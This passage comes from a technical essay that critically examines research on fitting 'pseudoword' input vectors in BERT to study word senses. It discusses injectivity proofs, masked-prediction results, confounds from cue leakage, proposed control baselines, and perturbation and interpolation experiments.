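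Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, found a similar problem with a different target, a model's scores for every possible next token. They searched over input vectors from random starts for up to 100,000 steps, then took the token nearest to the vector at each position. On a small model with vectors of 768 components, this recovered the exact text for 24.6% of random texts of one to ten tokens.

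Multiple solutions are unavoidable in that experiment because a ten-token text has 7,680 unknowns, while the model computes all 50,257 scores from one final vector of 768 numbers. A pseudoword fit is much more tightly constrained because it has a single unknown position and a full vector as its target.

But a search can also fail because it gets stuck. Skapars and colleagues reached a recovery rate of 79.5% with a method that searches over weighted mixtures of vocabulary tokens. Using mixtures alone recovered 23.4%, about the same as the plain search. The improvement came from changes to the optimiser, such as periodic resets and a steady pull of the search variables towards zero. Poor optimisation therefore accounts for many of the plain search's failures, and its recovery rate does not measure how many solutions exist.

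Of these experiments, Słowikowski and Majewski's GPT-2 fits, which recovered most texts one position at a time, resemble a pseudoword fit most closely. They suggest that a search often ends near the right token even if other solutions exist, at least from favourable starting points. One could check this in BERT by fitting vectors to words with only one sense and measuring how far the fitted vectors are from the words' ordinary vectors after layer normalisation.

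### Why injectivity proofs do not make the vector unique

Badger took the poor recovery as a sign that transformers lose most of the information in their input. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that left-to-right transformers almost surely lose none when the input is made of real tokens. With probability one over the random initial weights, every text up to the model's maximum length gives a different last-position vector, and training by gradient descent preserves this property.

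The proof treats the squared distance between the output vectors of two different texts as a function of the weights $\theta$. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights almost surely avoid. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts. There are finitely many pairs of texts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so random weights almost surely separate every pair.

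They also looked for collisions in about five billion comparisons among 100,000 texts and found none in any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001.

The last step of the proof does not work for continuous inputs, because there are uncountably many pairs of vectors. A simple function shows the problem:

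$$f_\theta(x) = x^2 - \theta x$$

Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ give the same output only if $\theta = x+x'$. For the inputs 1, 2 and 5, collisions occur only at $\theta = 3$, 6 and 7, so a randomly chosen $\theta$ almost surely makes $f_\theta$ injective on these three numbers. But $f_\theta$ is never injective over all real numbers, because $x$ and $\theta - x$ give the same output.

Related injectivity results have the same restriction. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) calls the finite number of possible texts "crucial" to its results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves injectivity at initialisation for countable sets of inputs, so its proof does not cover a continuum of inputs.

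For models normalised like BERT, the proof also fails at an earlier step, because no choice of weights gives different outputs for the vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{1}$. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that layer normalisation is not injective on continuous vectors, and recommend treating a language model as a function of token sequences instead.

Their recovery algorithm benefits from this restriction. It goes through the text position by position, tries tokens from the vocabulary, and accepts one when it reproduces the hidden state. It uses gradients only to help decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 with 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking about 28 seconds per text. An earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none of the texts.

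A pseudoword search has no list of candidates to check. If a similar theorem holds for BERT, no other vocabulary token in place of "in" would give exactly $\mathbf{x}_t$, but we still would not know how many vectors outside the vocabulary would.

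## Reading the vector's sense from masked predictions

Karidi and colleagues use BERT's predictions for another word in the sentence to infer whether a fitted pseudoword represents the temporal or locative sense of "in", since the pseudoword's 768 numbers do not show this by themselves. They put the pseudoword in the place of "in", replace the cue token "October" with the mask marker, and have BERT fill the blank in "The event is in ___". They count the vector as temporal if the most likely fillers are words such as "July" and "winter", and as locative if they are cities.

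A good fit does not guarantee sensible predictions at the blank. The ordinary vector for "in" fits perfectly, yet the model makes the same predictions with it whether the masked word was "October" or "London".

### The test sentences

The team's first experiment, which they call specialisation, uses 94 short English sentences that cover eight ambiguous words. Three verbs ("had", "started" and "run") and five prepositions ("in", "on", "for", "with" and "about") have 20 senses in total in the dataset. "Had", for instance, appears as an auxiliary ("I had slept") and with social events, food and medical conditions. Most senses have about five sentences. A linguist checked that the sentences were natural and unambiguous.

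One example is "The dinner is on Monday", where "on" is temporal. With the ordinary vector for "on", BERT's five most likely words for "The dinner is on ___" are "fire", "offer", "sale", "Friday" and "hold". Only "Friday" is a time. The others complete common phrases in which "on" has a different meaning. With the pseudoword, the five are "Sunday", "Saturday", "Thursday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", which are all times, although "Monday" is not among them.

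The team judged by hand whether each of the top five words fitted the original sense. Some decisions are debatable. After "It lasted for", they accepted "awhile" as a duration but not "forever", and they accepted "sale" as a purpose of a book. A few borderline words could not account for the differences they found. However, they give no figure for agreement between judges, and they don't say whether the judges knew which vector had produced a prediction, though blind judging would have been easy to arrange.

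### Results and baselines

Karidi and colleagues report two measures on 94 sentences. Sense match is the share of predictions that fit the original sense, counting either the top prediction for each sentence (94 in total) or the top five (470 in total). Word match is the share of sentences for which the masked word itself is among the 1, 5 or 20 most likely words.

| Measure | All, ordinary vector | All, pseudoword | Verbs, ordinary vector | Verbs, pseudoword | Prepositions, ordinary vector | Prepositions, pseudoword |
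|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense match, top 1 | 39.8% | 77.6% | 36.4% | 83.7% | 41.0% | 72.5% |
| Sense match, top 5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 67.0% | 42.7% | 63.5% |
| Word match, top 1 | 5.3% | 24.5% | 2.3% | 25.6% | 7.8% | 23.5% |
| Word match, top 5 | 17.0% | 51.1% | 11.6% | 55.8% | 21.6% | 47.1% |
| Word match, top 20 | 35.1% | 74.5% | 20.9% | 79.1% | 47.1% | 70.6% |

With pseudowords, the model's top prediction matches the chosen sense about twice as often as at baseline. (The baseline of 39.8% may be slightly off, since the figures for verbs and prepositions average to 38.9%, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The 94 sentences are not independent, because those for the same sense resemble each other, so the effective sample size is probably closer to 20, the number of senses. Even so, a gap of 38 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

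Without the cue, one would expect a baseline of about 40%. If BERT always chose the same sense for each of the eight words, it would be right for 8 of the 20 senses. In practice, the rest of the sentence can also favour a sense, and some predictions fit none, so the close match between the baseline and this estimate is partly a coincidence.

Some sentences test the method much more severely than others. For "I started the ___", the ordinary vector already gives "engine", "car", "motor", "truck" and "ignition", so a pseudoword fitted to "I started the bus" cannot improve on that. Sentences where the ordinary vector favours the wrong sense, such as "The dinner is on Monday", are the informative cases, and reporting their results separately would measure the technique better. Much larger models also have difficulty with less common senses. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi,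 Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) found that large models explain the meaning of a word in context with up to 98% accuracy, but *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports that they still often misclassify senses other than a word's main one.

As a second baseline, the BERT team replaced the pseudoword with random vectors, and they describe the accuracy as negligible. So whether BERT fills the blank with suitable words depends on the vector before it. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a random vector contains no information about the original sentence.

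### Information from the cue

The main weakness of the comparison is that the pseudoword, unlike the ordinary vector, was optimised to match a representation that BERT computed while "October" was visible. The pseudoword may therefore retain some information about "October". BERT could use that information to predict months after "October" is masked, even if "in" has not acquired a temporal sense.

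In the toy model of the previous section, $v$ was the temporal content that the input vector supplies by itself. In BERT that content could be "a time", "a month" or "October". The loss doesn't distinguish between them if the target contains all three, and a vector of 768 numbers is easily large enough to encode any of them.

The target very probably contains such details. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested how much the last-layer vector of one word reveals about the others in sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge". For each property, they trained a classifier on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 1,000. BERT's vector for the verb strongly reflected whether the object was singular or plural and whether it was animate. Even the vectors for "the" contained such information. With static vectors from GloVe, an older method, classifiers performed at chance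 except when given the vector of the word whose property was being tested, so the classifiers using BERT's vectors for other words must have relied on context.

They also had a classifier pick the exact subject noun from 30 candidates, using another word's vector. It did far better than chance but made many mistakes. General features of neighbouring words seem easier to recover than their identity. The identity may in principle be fully recoverable, if Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity result extends to BERT. But the difference between the traces that "October" and "July" leave at "in" may be too small or too obscure to affect BERT's predictions.

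Karidi and colleagues answer a version of this worry by pointing out that the top prediction is usually not the masked word, so the pseudoword has not simply memorised the cue. The two differ in 71 of the 94 sentences, which rules out copying as the whole explanation. The top-5 percentages correspond to 306 of 470 predictions fitting the sense, and 48 of those 306 were the masked word. Excluding the masked word, 258 of 422 predictions (61%) fit the sense, compared with 153 of 454 (34%) for the ordinary vector.

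The reply does not cover the possibility that the pseudoword has kept partial information about the cue. Related words tend to have similar rows in the embedding table, so an imprecise copy of "Monday" would also raise the scores of "Sunday" and "Tuesday", and one of these could get the highest score. We would therefore expect a list of other days of the week either from a temporal "on" or from a pseudoword that has kept an imprecise copy of "Monday".

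The word-match results alone can't settle this, because a vector that encoded only the right sense would also recover the masked word fairly often. If it restricted BERT's predictions to the twelve months, all equally likely, "October" would be in the top five 42% of the time and first 8% of the time. For the seven days of the week, the figures would be 71% and 14%, and for cities or foods they would be much lower.

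Among the top predictions with the right sense, about one in seven was the masked word itself with the ordinary vector (5 of about 37), compared with nearly one in three with pseudowords (23 of 73). If the pseudowords changed only the sense, the two shares should be similar. The numbers are small and come from partly different sentences, but they suggest that the pseudowords also contain information about the particular cue.

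Some of the paper's examples suggest the same thing. The pseudoword from "The event is in London" gives "London", "Dublin", "Edinburgh", "Paris" and "Sydney", all cities. For "The event is in Canada", vectors at or near the pseudoword give names of countries. Both sentences use "in" for a place, and they become identical once the cue is masked. A vector with a general locative sense should therefore give the same mixture of places for both. The pseudoword from "The clip is about a queen" gives "woman", "girl", "man", "child" and "boy". A clip can be about anything, but all five words refer to people, and the first two refer to females.

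If senses were divided finely enough that being in a city differed slightly from being in a country, the pseudoword would represent one use of "in" in one sentence, which is less than a disambiguated version of the word. The narrower reading also fits a later experiment, in which pseudowords moved to a new sentence often still produced the old cue.

### Controls with the same information

A fairer baseline would have the same information about the cue as the pseudoword but no sense-specific vector for "in". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this principle to methods that use a second language model to describe a model's internal vectors in words, comparing them with a prompt that contained only the original text. On six sets of questions, such as a country's currency, the text-only prompt averaged 64% correct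 with Llama 3. One method that used internal vectors also averaged 64%, and another averaged 38%. The methods' correct answers were therefore no evidence that they had revealed anything beyond the text.

A simple control for pseudowords would keep the ordinary vector for "in" and put the cue elsewhere in the text, as in "The month is October. The event is in ___". If BERT then matched the sense in about 78% of cases, a high score would not require a special vector for "in". But this control changes the text, and BERT might just repeat a word from it.

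A closer match would fit a pseudoword to a different word in the same sentence. One would store the contextual representation of "The" in "The event is in October", fit an input vector at position 1, and mask "October". "In" would keep its ordinary vector. The target for "The" also comes from a sentence with a visible cue, and the search is the same, but "the" has no temporal and locative senses. If its pseudoword also made months likely, information about the cue could reach the blank without any change in the sense of "in". The difference

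$$M_{\text{in}} - M_{\text{the}}$$

where $M$ is the sense match at the blank, would estimate how much depends on the ambiguous word. "The" is further from the blank, so it would be sensible to test "is" and "event" as well.

This follows the logic of a standard check on probing classifiers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels, trained a second classifier to predict them, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They called the difference selectivity. A classifier that does well on random labels can evidently memorise, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation. The check is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it the same way.

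Researchers can also design controls for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied classifiers that predict whether a model's intermediate state will help it solve a task. Earlier and later states had different success rates, so a classifier might have learned only a state's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone could not explain the results.

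Controls also rest on assumptions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real labels, although other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper therefore presents the result as a reason to doubt that random labels exclude information from the representation. A similar problem could arise with "The", because BERT might store at several positions the fact that the sentence is about a time. The subtraction would then remove some real information about the sense, so the difference would be a cautious estimate.

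To separate the sense from the identity of the cue, one can compare pseudowords fitted with different cues. Let $p_c(w)$ be the probability of the word $w$ at the blank when BERT uses the pseudoword fitted with cue $c$. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{October}}(\text{October})}{p_{\text{London}}(\text{October})} = \frac{p_{\text{October}}(\text{October})}{p_{\text{July}}(\text{October})} \times \frac{p_{\text{July}}(\text{October})}{p_{\text{London}}(\text{October})}$$

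The first factor on the right is the advantage of fitting the pseudoword with "October" rather than another month. The second is the advantage of fitting it with any month rather than a place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "October" is 10% with its own pseudoword, 8% with the one from "July" and 0.1% with the one from "London". The total advantage is then 1.25 times 80, or 100, so very little of it is specific to "October".

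The second factor still mixes the temporal sense with the fact that both cues are months. Replacing "July" with a temporal cue of another kind, such as "winter", would help separate the two. If the pseudoword for "winter" gave "October" a probability of 2%, the same total would be 5 times 20, and the factor of 20 would be much better evidence of a general temporal sense. This analysis needs only several cues of different kinds in the same sentence.

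### Comparison with probing classifiers

Karidi and colleagues say their method avoids two shortcomings of most probes. A classifier's results depend strongly on the dataset used to train and test it, and they describe a whole population of examples rather than individual ones. The pseudoword method trains no classifier and gives a result for each sentence. If an average looks odd, a reader can go back to a sentence such as "The dinner is on Monday" and see which words BERT predicted.

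Masked predictions also show that the information in the vector can affect BERT's behaviour, whereas a classifier may detect a property that the model never uses. This is an advantage, but it concerns the effect of the fitted input vector and doesn't establish that BERT uses the original contextual representation of "in" in the same way.

The method adds an optimiser, so the result may depend on the random starts and the stopping rule. A trained classifier can at least be tested on new examples, whereas a pseudoword comes from a single example and is tested on the masked version of the same sentence.

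Optimised input vectors can pick up patterns from the data used to train them. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained input vectors to make the same version of BERT, with its weights frozen, complete facts such as a person's place of birth. Accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for prompts written by people. When they repeated the training on a BERT with random weights, which had learned no facts, the model still gave some correct answers. Most of these came from always giving the most common answer in the training data.

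They then set aside the facts that simple models could predict from the training data. Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 75.6% on these easier facts but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest, so much of the overall improvement probably came from patterns in the training data. The pseudoword search is less prone to this problem because its loss doesn't include the word that BERT should predict. Information about the answer enters the search only through the target representation and the visible cue.

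The pseudoword method also adds human judgement, because a person has to decide which fillers fit a sense, whereas a classifier needs labels for its training examples. It requires sentences in which a single word settles the sense. The team wrote these themselves, so the results still depend on a dataset, though in a different way from a classifier's. The team expect pseudowords from longer texts to be less clearly targeted, because more of the context could end up in the vector.

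### Evidence from the contextual representations themselves

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, used a simpler test of whether BERT distinguishes senses, which needs no optimiser or trained classifier. They took sentences in which people had labelled the sense of a word, and averaged the word's contextual representations for each sense. They then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the most similar average, measured by cosine. They tested BERT and three related models, all with bidirectional attention, without changing their weights.

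On SemCor, a collection of texts from the 1960s, the version of BERT used in the pseudoword paper scored 41.8 out of 100 in its first layer, 69.7 in its tenth and 68.1 in its last. The words had 2.8 senses on average, so the last two scores are well above guessing. On example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, the last layer scored 87.5. BERT's contextual representations therefore contain much information about senses, and a target from the last layer loses little of it. The choice of layer would matter far more in another model, DeBERTa-v3, whose SemCor score fell from 71 in the middle layers to 55 in the last.

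These results make it more plausible that a pseudoword could acquire a sense from its target, at least for verbs. SemCor's labels come from WordNet, which has no prepositions, so the SemCor scores provide no evidence about "in" or "for". The averages may also contain the same mixture of sense and context as the pseudowords, since words used in the same sense tend to appear near similar words.

The gap between the two collections supports this suspicion. Teglia and colleagues ruled out the number of senses per word and unequal numbers of examples as explanations, and attribute the gap mainly to the examples themselves. In the seventh layer of DeBERTa-v3, the average cosine similarity between dictionary examples was 0.69 within a sense and 0.18 between senses of the same word. In SemCor, the figures were 0.61 and 0.48. Dictionary examples make the task easier because they show each sense in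 typical contexts that differ clearly from those of the word's other senses. The pseudoword sentences make it easier still, with short, fixed patterns and cues chosen for their contrast, so the 77.6% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary text.

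## Moving the vector: perturbation and interpolation

Karidi and colleagues hypothesised that each sense of a word has a "nicely defined" region of the space, but they did not specify the region's shape. It could be a ball around a pseudoword in which most points have the same sense, or a curved surface of such points. The hypothesis would be wrong if points with different senses were too scattered for a simple boundary to separate them.

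The perturbation test moves a vector away from a pseudoword in a random direction. The interpolation test moves a vector along the straight line from one pseudoword to another with a different sense.

### Random directions

For each of the 94 sentences from the first experiment, the team rescaled the pseudoword to length 1 and drew ten random directions. In each direction, they took points at cosine distances $e$ from the pseudoword, ranging from 0 to 1.8 in steps of 0.2. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 1 for those at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. For each new vector, they judged BERT's five most likely words for the masked cue as before.

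If $\mathbf{z}^*$ is the rescaled pseudoword and $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the new point is

$$\mathbf{w}' = (1-e)\,\mathbf{z}^* + \sqrt{1-(1-e)^2}\;\mathbf{w}$$

The squares of the two coefficients sum to 1, so $\mathbf{w}'$ also has length 1. Its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{z}^*$ is $1-e$, because $\mathbf{w}$ contributes nothing to the dot product. Subtracting a random direction's component along $\mathbf{z}^*$ makes it orthogonal to $\mathbf{z}^*$, and rescaling restores its length to 1. In 768 dimensions, this component is typically only about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$.

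| Distance $e$ | Cosine similarity with $\mathbf{z}^*$ | Angle | Coefficient of $\mathbf{w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 53° | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 66° | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 90° | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 143° | 0.60 |

Even the smallest step turns the vector by 37 degrees, so the test provides little information about vectors very close to a pseudoword. At $e=0.6$ the similarity is only 0.4, and the random part has more than twice the weight of the pseudoword. At $e=1$ the new vector contains none of the pseudoword, and at larger values of $e$ it contains a negative multiple of it.

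The team report how often the predictions fit the original sense in each of three distance bands. The last row gives the first experiment's rates for the ordinary input vector.

| Input vector | Same sense, top 1 | Same sense, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ from 0 to 0.4 | 74.9% | 63.9% |
| $e$ from 0.6 to 1 | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| $e$ from 1.2 to 1.8 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary vector | 39.8% | 36.0% |

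The first band includes $e=0$, the pseudoword itself. If its rate is 77.6%, as in the first experiment, the rates at 0.2 and 0.4 average about 74%. Turning the vector by 37 to 53 degrees would then lower the rate by only about four percentage points.

The middle band includes $e=1$, where the vector is random. If the rate at that distance is as low as in the outer band, the rates at 0.6 and 0.8 average about 47%, above the ordinary vector's 39.8%. Separate figures for each distance would be more useful than the bands.

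This tolerance is less surprising than the angles suggest. Suppose BERT's output depended on the vector's component along one direction, and the pseudoword had a component of 0.3 there. At $e=0.6$, the pseudoword would still contribute $0.4\times 0.3 = 0.12$. The random part would typically contribute only about $0.92\times 0.036 = 0.033$, with either sign, because it is spread over 768 dimensions. So a similarity of 0.4, though well below 1, is much larger than the similarities that arise by chance.

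The rescaling could have affected the results, because the length of an input vector affects BERT's output. However, for the sentences with "London", "Monday", "queen" and "minute" as cues, the top five words at $e=0$ are the same as in the other experiments, whose descriptions mention no rescaling. The change in length therefore seems to have had little effect, at least at $e=0$.

### Sense voids

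When the input vector is far from a pseudoword, BERT's predictions often make no sense with the original word. For "The event is in Canada", small values of $e$ give names of countries. From $e=0.6$ onwards, the predictions include "annual", "amateur", "contested", "open" and "free", none of which can follow "The event is in". Karidi and colleagues use the term "sense void" for a region of input space where the predictions fit no intelligible sense of the word.

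The distance at which a void begins varies. For "The event is in London", BERT still predicts "London", "Toronto", "Dublin", "Melbourne" and "Sydney" at $e=0.6$. At $e=1.2$ it predicts "free" and four fragments of words, such as "actic" and "atic". For "The dinner is on Monday", the days of the week have already disappeared at $e=0.6$, and BERT predicts "free", "open", "served", "prepared" and "closed".

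But a void for "in" or "on" need not be a void for every word. If the vector stood for an adverb such as "now", "annual" and "free" would fit well, as in "The event is now free", and so would "served", as in "The dinner is now served". The fragments would make sense if the vector resembled the first part of a rare word, because BERT's tokenizer uses them only to continue a word. In these examples, BERT may no longer represent the vector as a preposition.

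One could check this by looking at what BERT predicts at the focus position. Karidi and colleagues did so for the pseudowords but don't report it for vectors at a distance from them. If BERT predicted "now" or "still" for a distant vector, the supposed void would belong to another word. A spread of unrelated tokens would be better evidence that the region has no sense.

The scoring is also less reliable for distant vectors, because BERT can predict a word that counts as correct from the rest of the sentence. After "It lasted for", BERT still predicts "hours", "awhile", "minutes" and "longer" at $e=1.8$, and all four count as matches. The word "lasted" probably makes durations likely, whatever the next vector is.

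The clearest example is "The clip is about a ___". In "The clip is about a queen", "about" introduces a topic, and in "The clip is about a minute", it means "approximately". At $e=1.8$, both pseudowords lead to predictions such as "documentary", "video" and "photograph". All five predictions count as correct for the topic sense, and all five count as wrong for the "approximately" sense. Yet both lists would fit equally well if BERT were completing "The clip is just a ___". The 14.1% in the outer band therefore probably includes many answers that do not depend on the pseudoword.

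### From one sense to another

For the second test, the team wrote 40 pairs of sentences that differ in the cue and, where necessary, an article. The pairs cover seven ambiguous words and 16 senses. With $\mathbf{z}^*_1$ and $\mathbf{z}^*_2$ as the two pseudowords, the points on the line between them are

$$\mathbf{z}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}^*_1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{z}^*_2, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

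Karidi and colleagues used 20 values of $\alpha$ and judged whether each of the top five predictions fitted the first sense, the second or neither. On average, the top predictions shift gradually from the first sense to the second. The pair "The event is in London" and "The event is in August" behaves as one would hope:

| $\alpha$ | Five likeliest words for "The event is in ___" |
|---|---|
| 0 | London, Dublin, Edinburgh, Paris, Sydney |
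| 0.4 | Toronto, London, June, Dublin, Melbourne |
| 0.8 | June, July, March, September, April |
| 1 | July, September, June, March, August |

A gradual average does not imply that individual transitions are gradual. If all 40 pairs switched abruptly, but at values of $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would still be a straight line. The team describe a sharp border in some pairs and, in others, a zone in between where the predictions mix the two senses or fit neither. They plot a few departures from the main trend and call them "quite rare", without giving a count. The gradual decline with distance in the perturbation test could also be an average of abrupt individual changes.

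For "The clip is about a minute" and "The clip is about a queen", the list at $\alpha=0.8$ is "woman", "man", "minute", "day" and "year", which mixes topics and durations. Between "The dinner is on the plate" and "The dinner is on Wednesday", the predictions at $\alpha=0.4$ are mostly words such as "same", "usual" and "winner", which fit neither sense. The blank in this pair also follows "the", which makes it a poor fit for the name of a day.

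Sometimes a pseudoword at one end of an interpolation doesn't represent the intended sense. The pseudoword from "I had cake" should make the model predict foods, but it predicts "anxiety", "it", "worry", "energy" and "power". Interpolating between this vector and the one from "I had gone" therefore can't show what lies between the two senses.

The value of $\alpha$ at which a switch occurs is also hard to interpret. Position and segment vectors are the same at both ends, so the sum that BERT normalises is

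$$\mathbf{s}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}_1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{s}_2$$

where $\mathbf{s}_1$ and $\mathbf{s}_2$ are the sums for the two pseudowords. Layer normalisation removes the overall scale of $\mathbf{s}_\alpha$, but the longer of the two sums still dominates the mixture. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their components, the two have equal influence at

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

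When $\sigma_2$ is three times $\sigma_1$, this value is 0.25 instead of 0.5. These lengths depend largely on the random starts. For "I started the car" and "I started the book", "engine" and "car" are still the top two words at $\alpha=0.8$. This could mean that the device sense occupies most of the line, or only that its pseudoword is longer. Normalising both sums before mixing them would remove the ambiguity.

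Interpolation also stays closer to the pseudowords than the perturbation test does. If two pseudowords are at right angles, every point on the line between them is within 45 degrees of the nearer one. That is a cosine distance of at most 0.29, which falls within the first band, where most vectors kept their sense. Without the actual angles between the pseudowords, one can't say how far the midpoints are from both ends, but a long void between two senses would be surprising unless the angle were much larger than 90 degrees.

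### Mixtures of "apples" and "bananas"

Similar experiments on newer models start from the vectors of real words, which avoids the uncertainty of the fitting step. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the input vectors of "apples" and "bananas" in six left-to-right models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and had 7 to 14 billion weights. They put the mixed vector into a question and recorded the probabilities of the next word.

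When Llama 3 was asked whether the mixture was red, its answer changed smoothly from "yes" at the apple end to "no" at the banana end. It answered "yes" all along the line when asked whether the mixture was a fruit. With the mixture in the gap, it also continued the unfinished sentence "Alice bought some ___ at the" in an ordinary way at every point. In a similar test with "cats" and "dogs", the answer to whether the mixture was an animal was always "yes", while the answer to whether it meows depended on its position on the line.

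When asked for the most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and partly Gemma 2 gave green the highest probability for intermediate vectors, rather than the red of apples or the yellow of bananas. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit in between, with its own colour. When they asked the models to repeat the mixed word, only tokens related to apples or bananas had notable probability, so the mixture did not coincide with the vector of a third fruit.

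A simpler explanation for the colour is that apples and bananas can both be green. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives red 50%, green 35% and yellow 5% for apples, and yellow 50%, green 35% and red 5% for bananas. Averaging the two distributions gives 35% for green and 27.5% each for red and yellow, so green is the most likely colour at the midpoint even though its probability hasn't changed. The result would suggest more than a blend only if the probability of green rose clearly above its values at both ends.

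Marro and colleagues applied a test of this kind to a larger set of questions. For each of 50 pairs of objects, they wrote four yes/no questions, one about a property of both objects, one about a property of only the first, one about a property of only the second, and one about a property of neither. They moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. They had to exclude pairs where the two sentences had different numbers of tokens, which left 59% of the questions overall, but only 34% for Llama 2 and Phi 3.

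In 20.8% of the remaining cases (32.4% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Gemma 2), the probability of "yes" or "no" was outside the range between its two endpoint values by at least 0.05. In the other cases, about four fifths, the answer for a mixture stayed between the answers for the two objects or within 0.05 of that range. The cases outside the range show that the models do not simply average the two answers, but they aren't enough to show that the models represent a new kind of object, because a nonlinear function can easily overshoot its endpoint values.

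The researchers also measured how abruptly the answers change by dividing the steepest slope along the line by the total variation in probability. A change at a constant rate gives 1, and a change confined to one of the 40 steps would give about 40. The ratio averaged 6.2, with a range from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. If the whole change happened at the steepest rate, it would take up about a sixth of the line, so the transition is uneven but more gradual than a jump. The measure becomes unreliable when the probability hardly varies.

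### Whether a mixture keeps both meanings

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that the smaller part of a mixture usually has little effect on a model's predictions. They studied soft thinking, a method that gives a model, as it reasons, a weighted mixture of token vectors instead of the vector of one chosen token. The weights are the probabilities that the model has just assigned to the tokens. Across nearly a million such steps in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the predictions after the mixture were almost the same as those after the most likely token alone, and usually very different from those after the second most likely token.

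In many of these steps one token has nearly all the weight, which makes the result less surprising. A more informative test used weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens that lead to very different continuations. Wu and colleagues applied the model's final prediction step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words ranked highly at each layer. In the first two or three layers, words associated with both tokens became more prominent. In later layers, words associated with the first token dominated, while those associated with the second became less prominent.

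Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, mixed 3, 10 or 15 likely tokens with equal weights. In the middle layers, the results were still close to those for the single most likely token. This may be because the earlier text already makes that token more likely than the others. However, mixing three tokens equally reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 97.1% to 94.0% and made the answers about a quarter longer.

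In another test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions in Pythia-1B. The trained model's next-word predictions became concentrated in the final layers, while those of a copy with random weights remained spread out. The concentration developed gradually during training. They take this as evidence that training to predict the next word makes a model commit to one token. But a concentrated prediction shows only that the model strongly favours some next word, not that it has interpreted the mixture as one of the mixed tokens.

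These results make sharp borders between word senses more plausible, but they don't settle whether BERT has them. The two tokens in Wu's balanced mixtures were chosen for their different continuations, whereas apples and bananas are alike in most respects. A pair of pseudowords for "in" falls somewhere between these cases, because the two share a grammatical role but have different continuations.

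The list of top words locates a border only roughly, because a word enters or leaves the list abruptly even when its probability changes slowly. A better measure would be the total probability of cities and of months at the blank for each value of $\alpha$.

### How much of a region the tests can detect

Ten random directions, though a small sample in 768 dimensions, give some information about the proportion of directions in which a sense is preserved. If all ten vectors at some distance keep the sense, one can be 95% confident that at least 74% of all directions at that distance keep it. This is relevant to the hypothesis that there is a ball in which most points have the same sense.

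Random directions are much worse at finding exceptions, because they are nearly at right angles to any particular direction, including the one towards another sense. They would almost always miss a narrow region where the sense changes quickly. One could find the nearest border by searching for the smallest change that makes months more likely than cities, using the same gradients as in the fit. That change could be far smaller than 0.2.

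Interpolation tests only the straight line between two pseudowords. If the line between two pseudowords with the same sense crosses a void, a curved path might still connect them without leaving the sense. There may also be voids near a line that crosses none. The average of several pseudowords with one sense works badly in new sentences, which suggests that the region for a sense may not be convex (containing every straight line between its points), although the poor results may also come from the new sentences.

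The perturbation test also varies only the vector's direction, not its length. Length appears to matter in GPT-J, an open left-to-right model. In the forum post *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) found that the kinds of definition GPT-J gives for arbitrary vectors depend on their distance from the average of all token vectors. The follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void III*, focuses on direction instead, repeatedly displacing both token vectors and random vectors much as in the BERT experiment.

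Results for eight English words may also not carry over to other words. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined how vocabulary vectors are arranged in four models, including GPT-2, in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius of each token. If the vectors lay on a smooth surface, this count would grow roughly as a fixed power of the radius, with the surface's dimension as the exponent.

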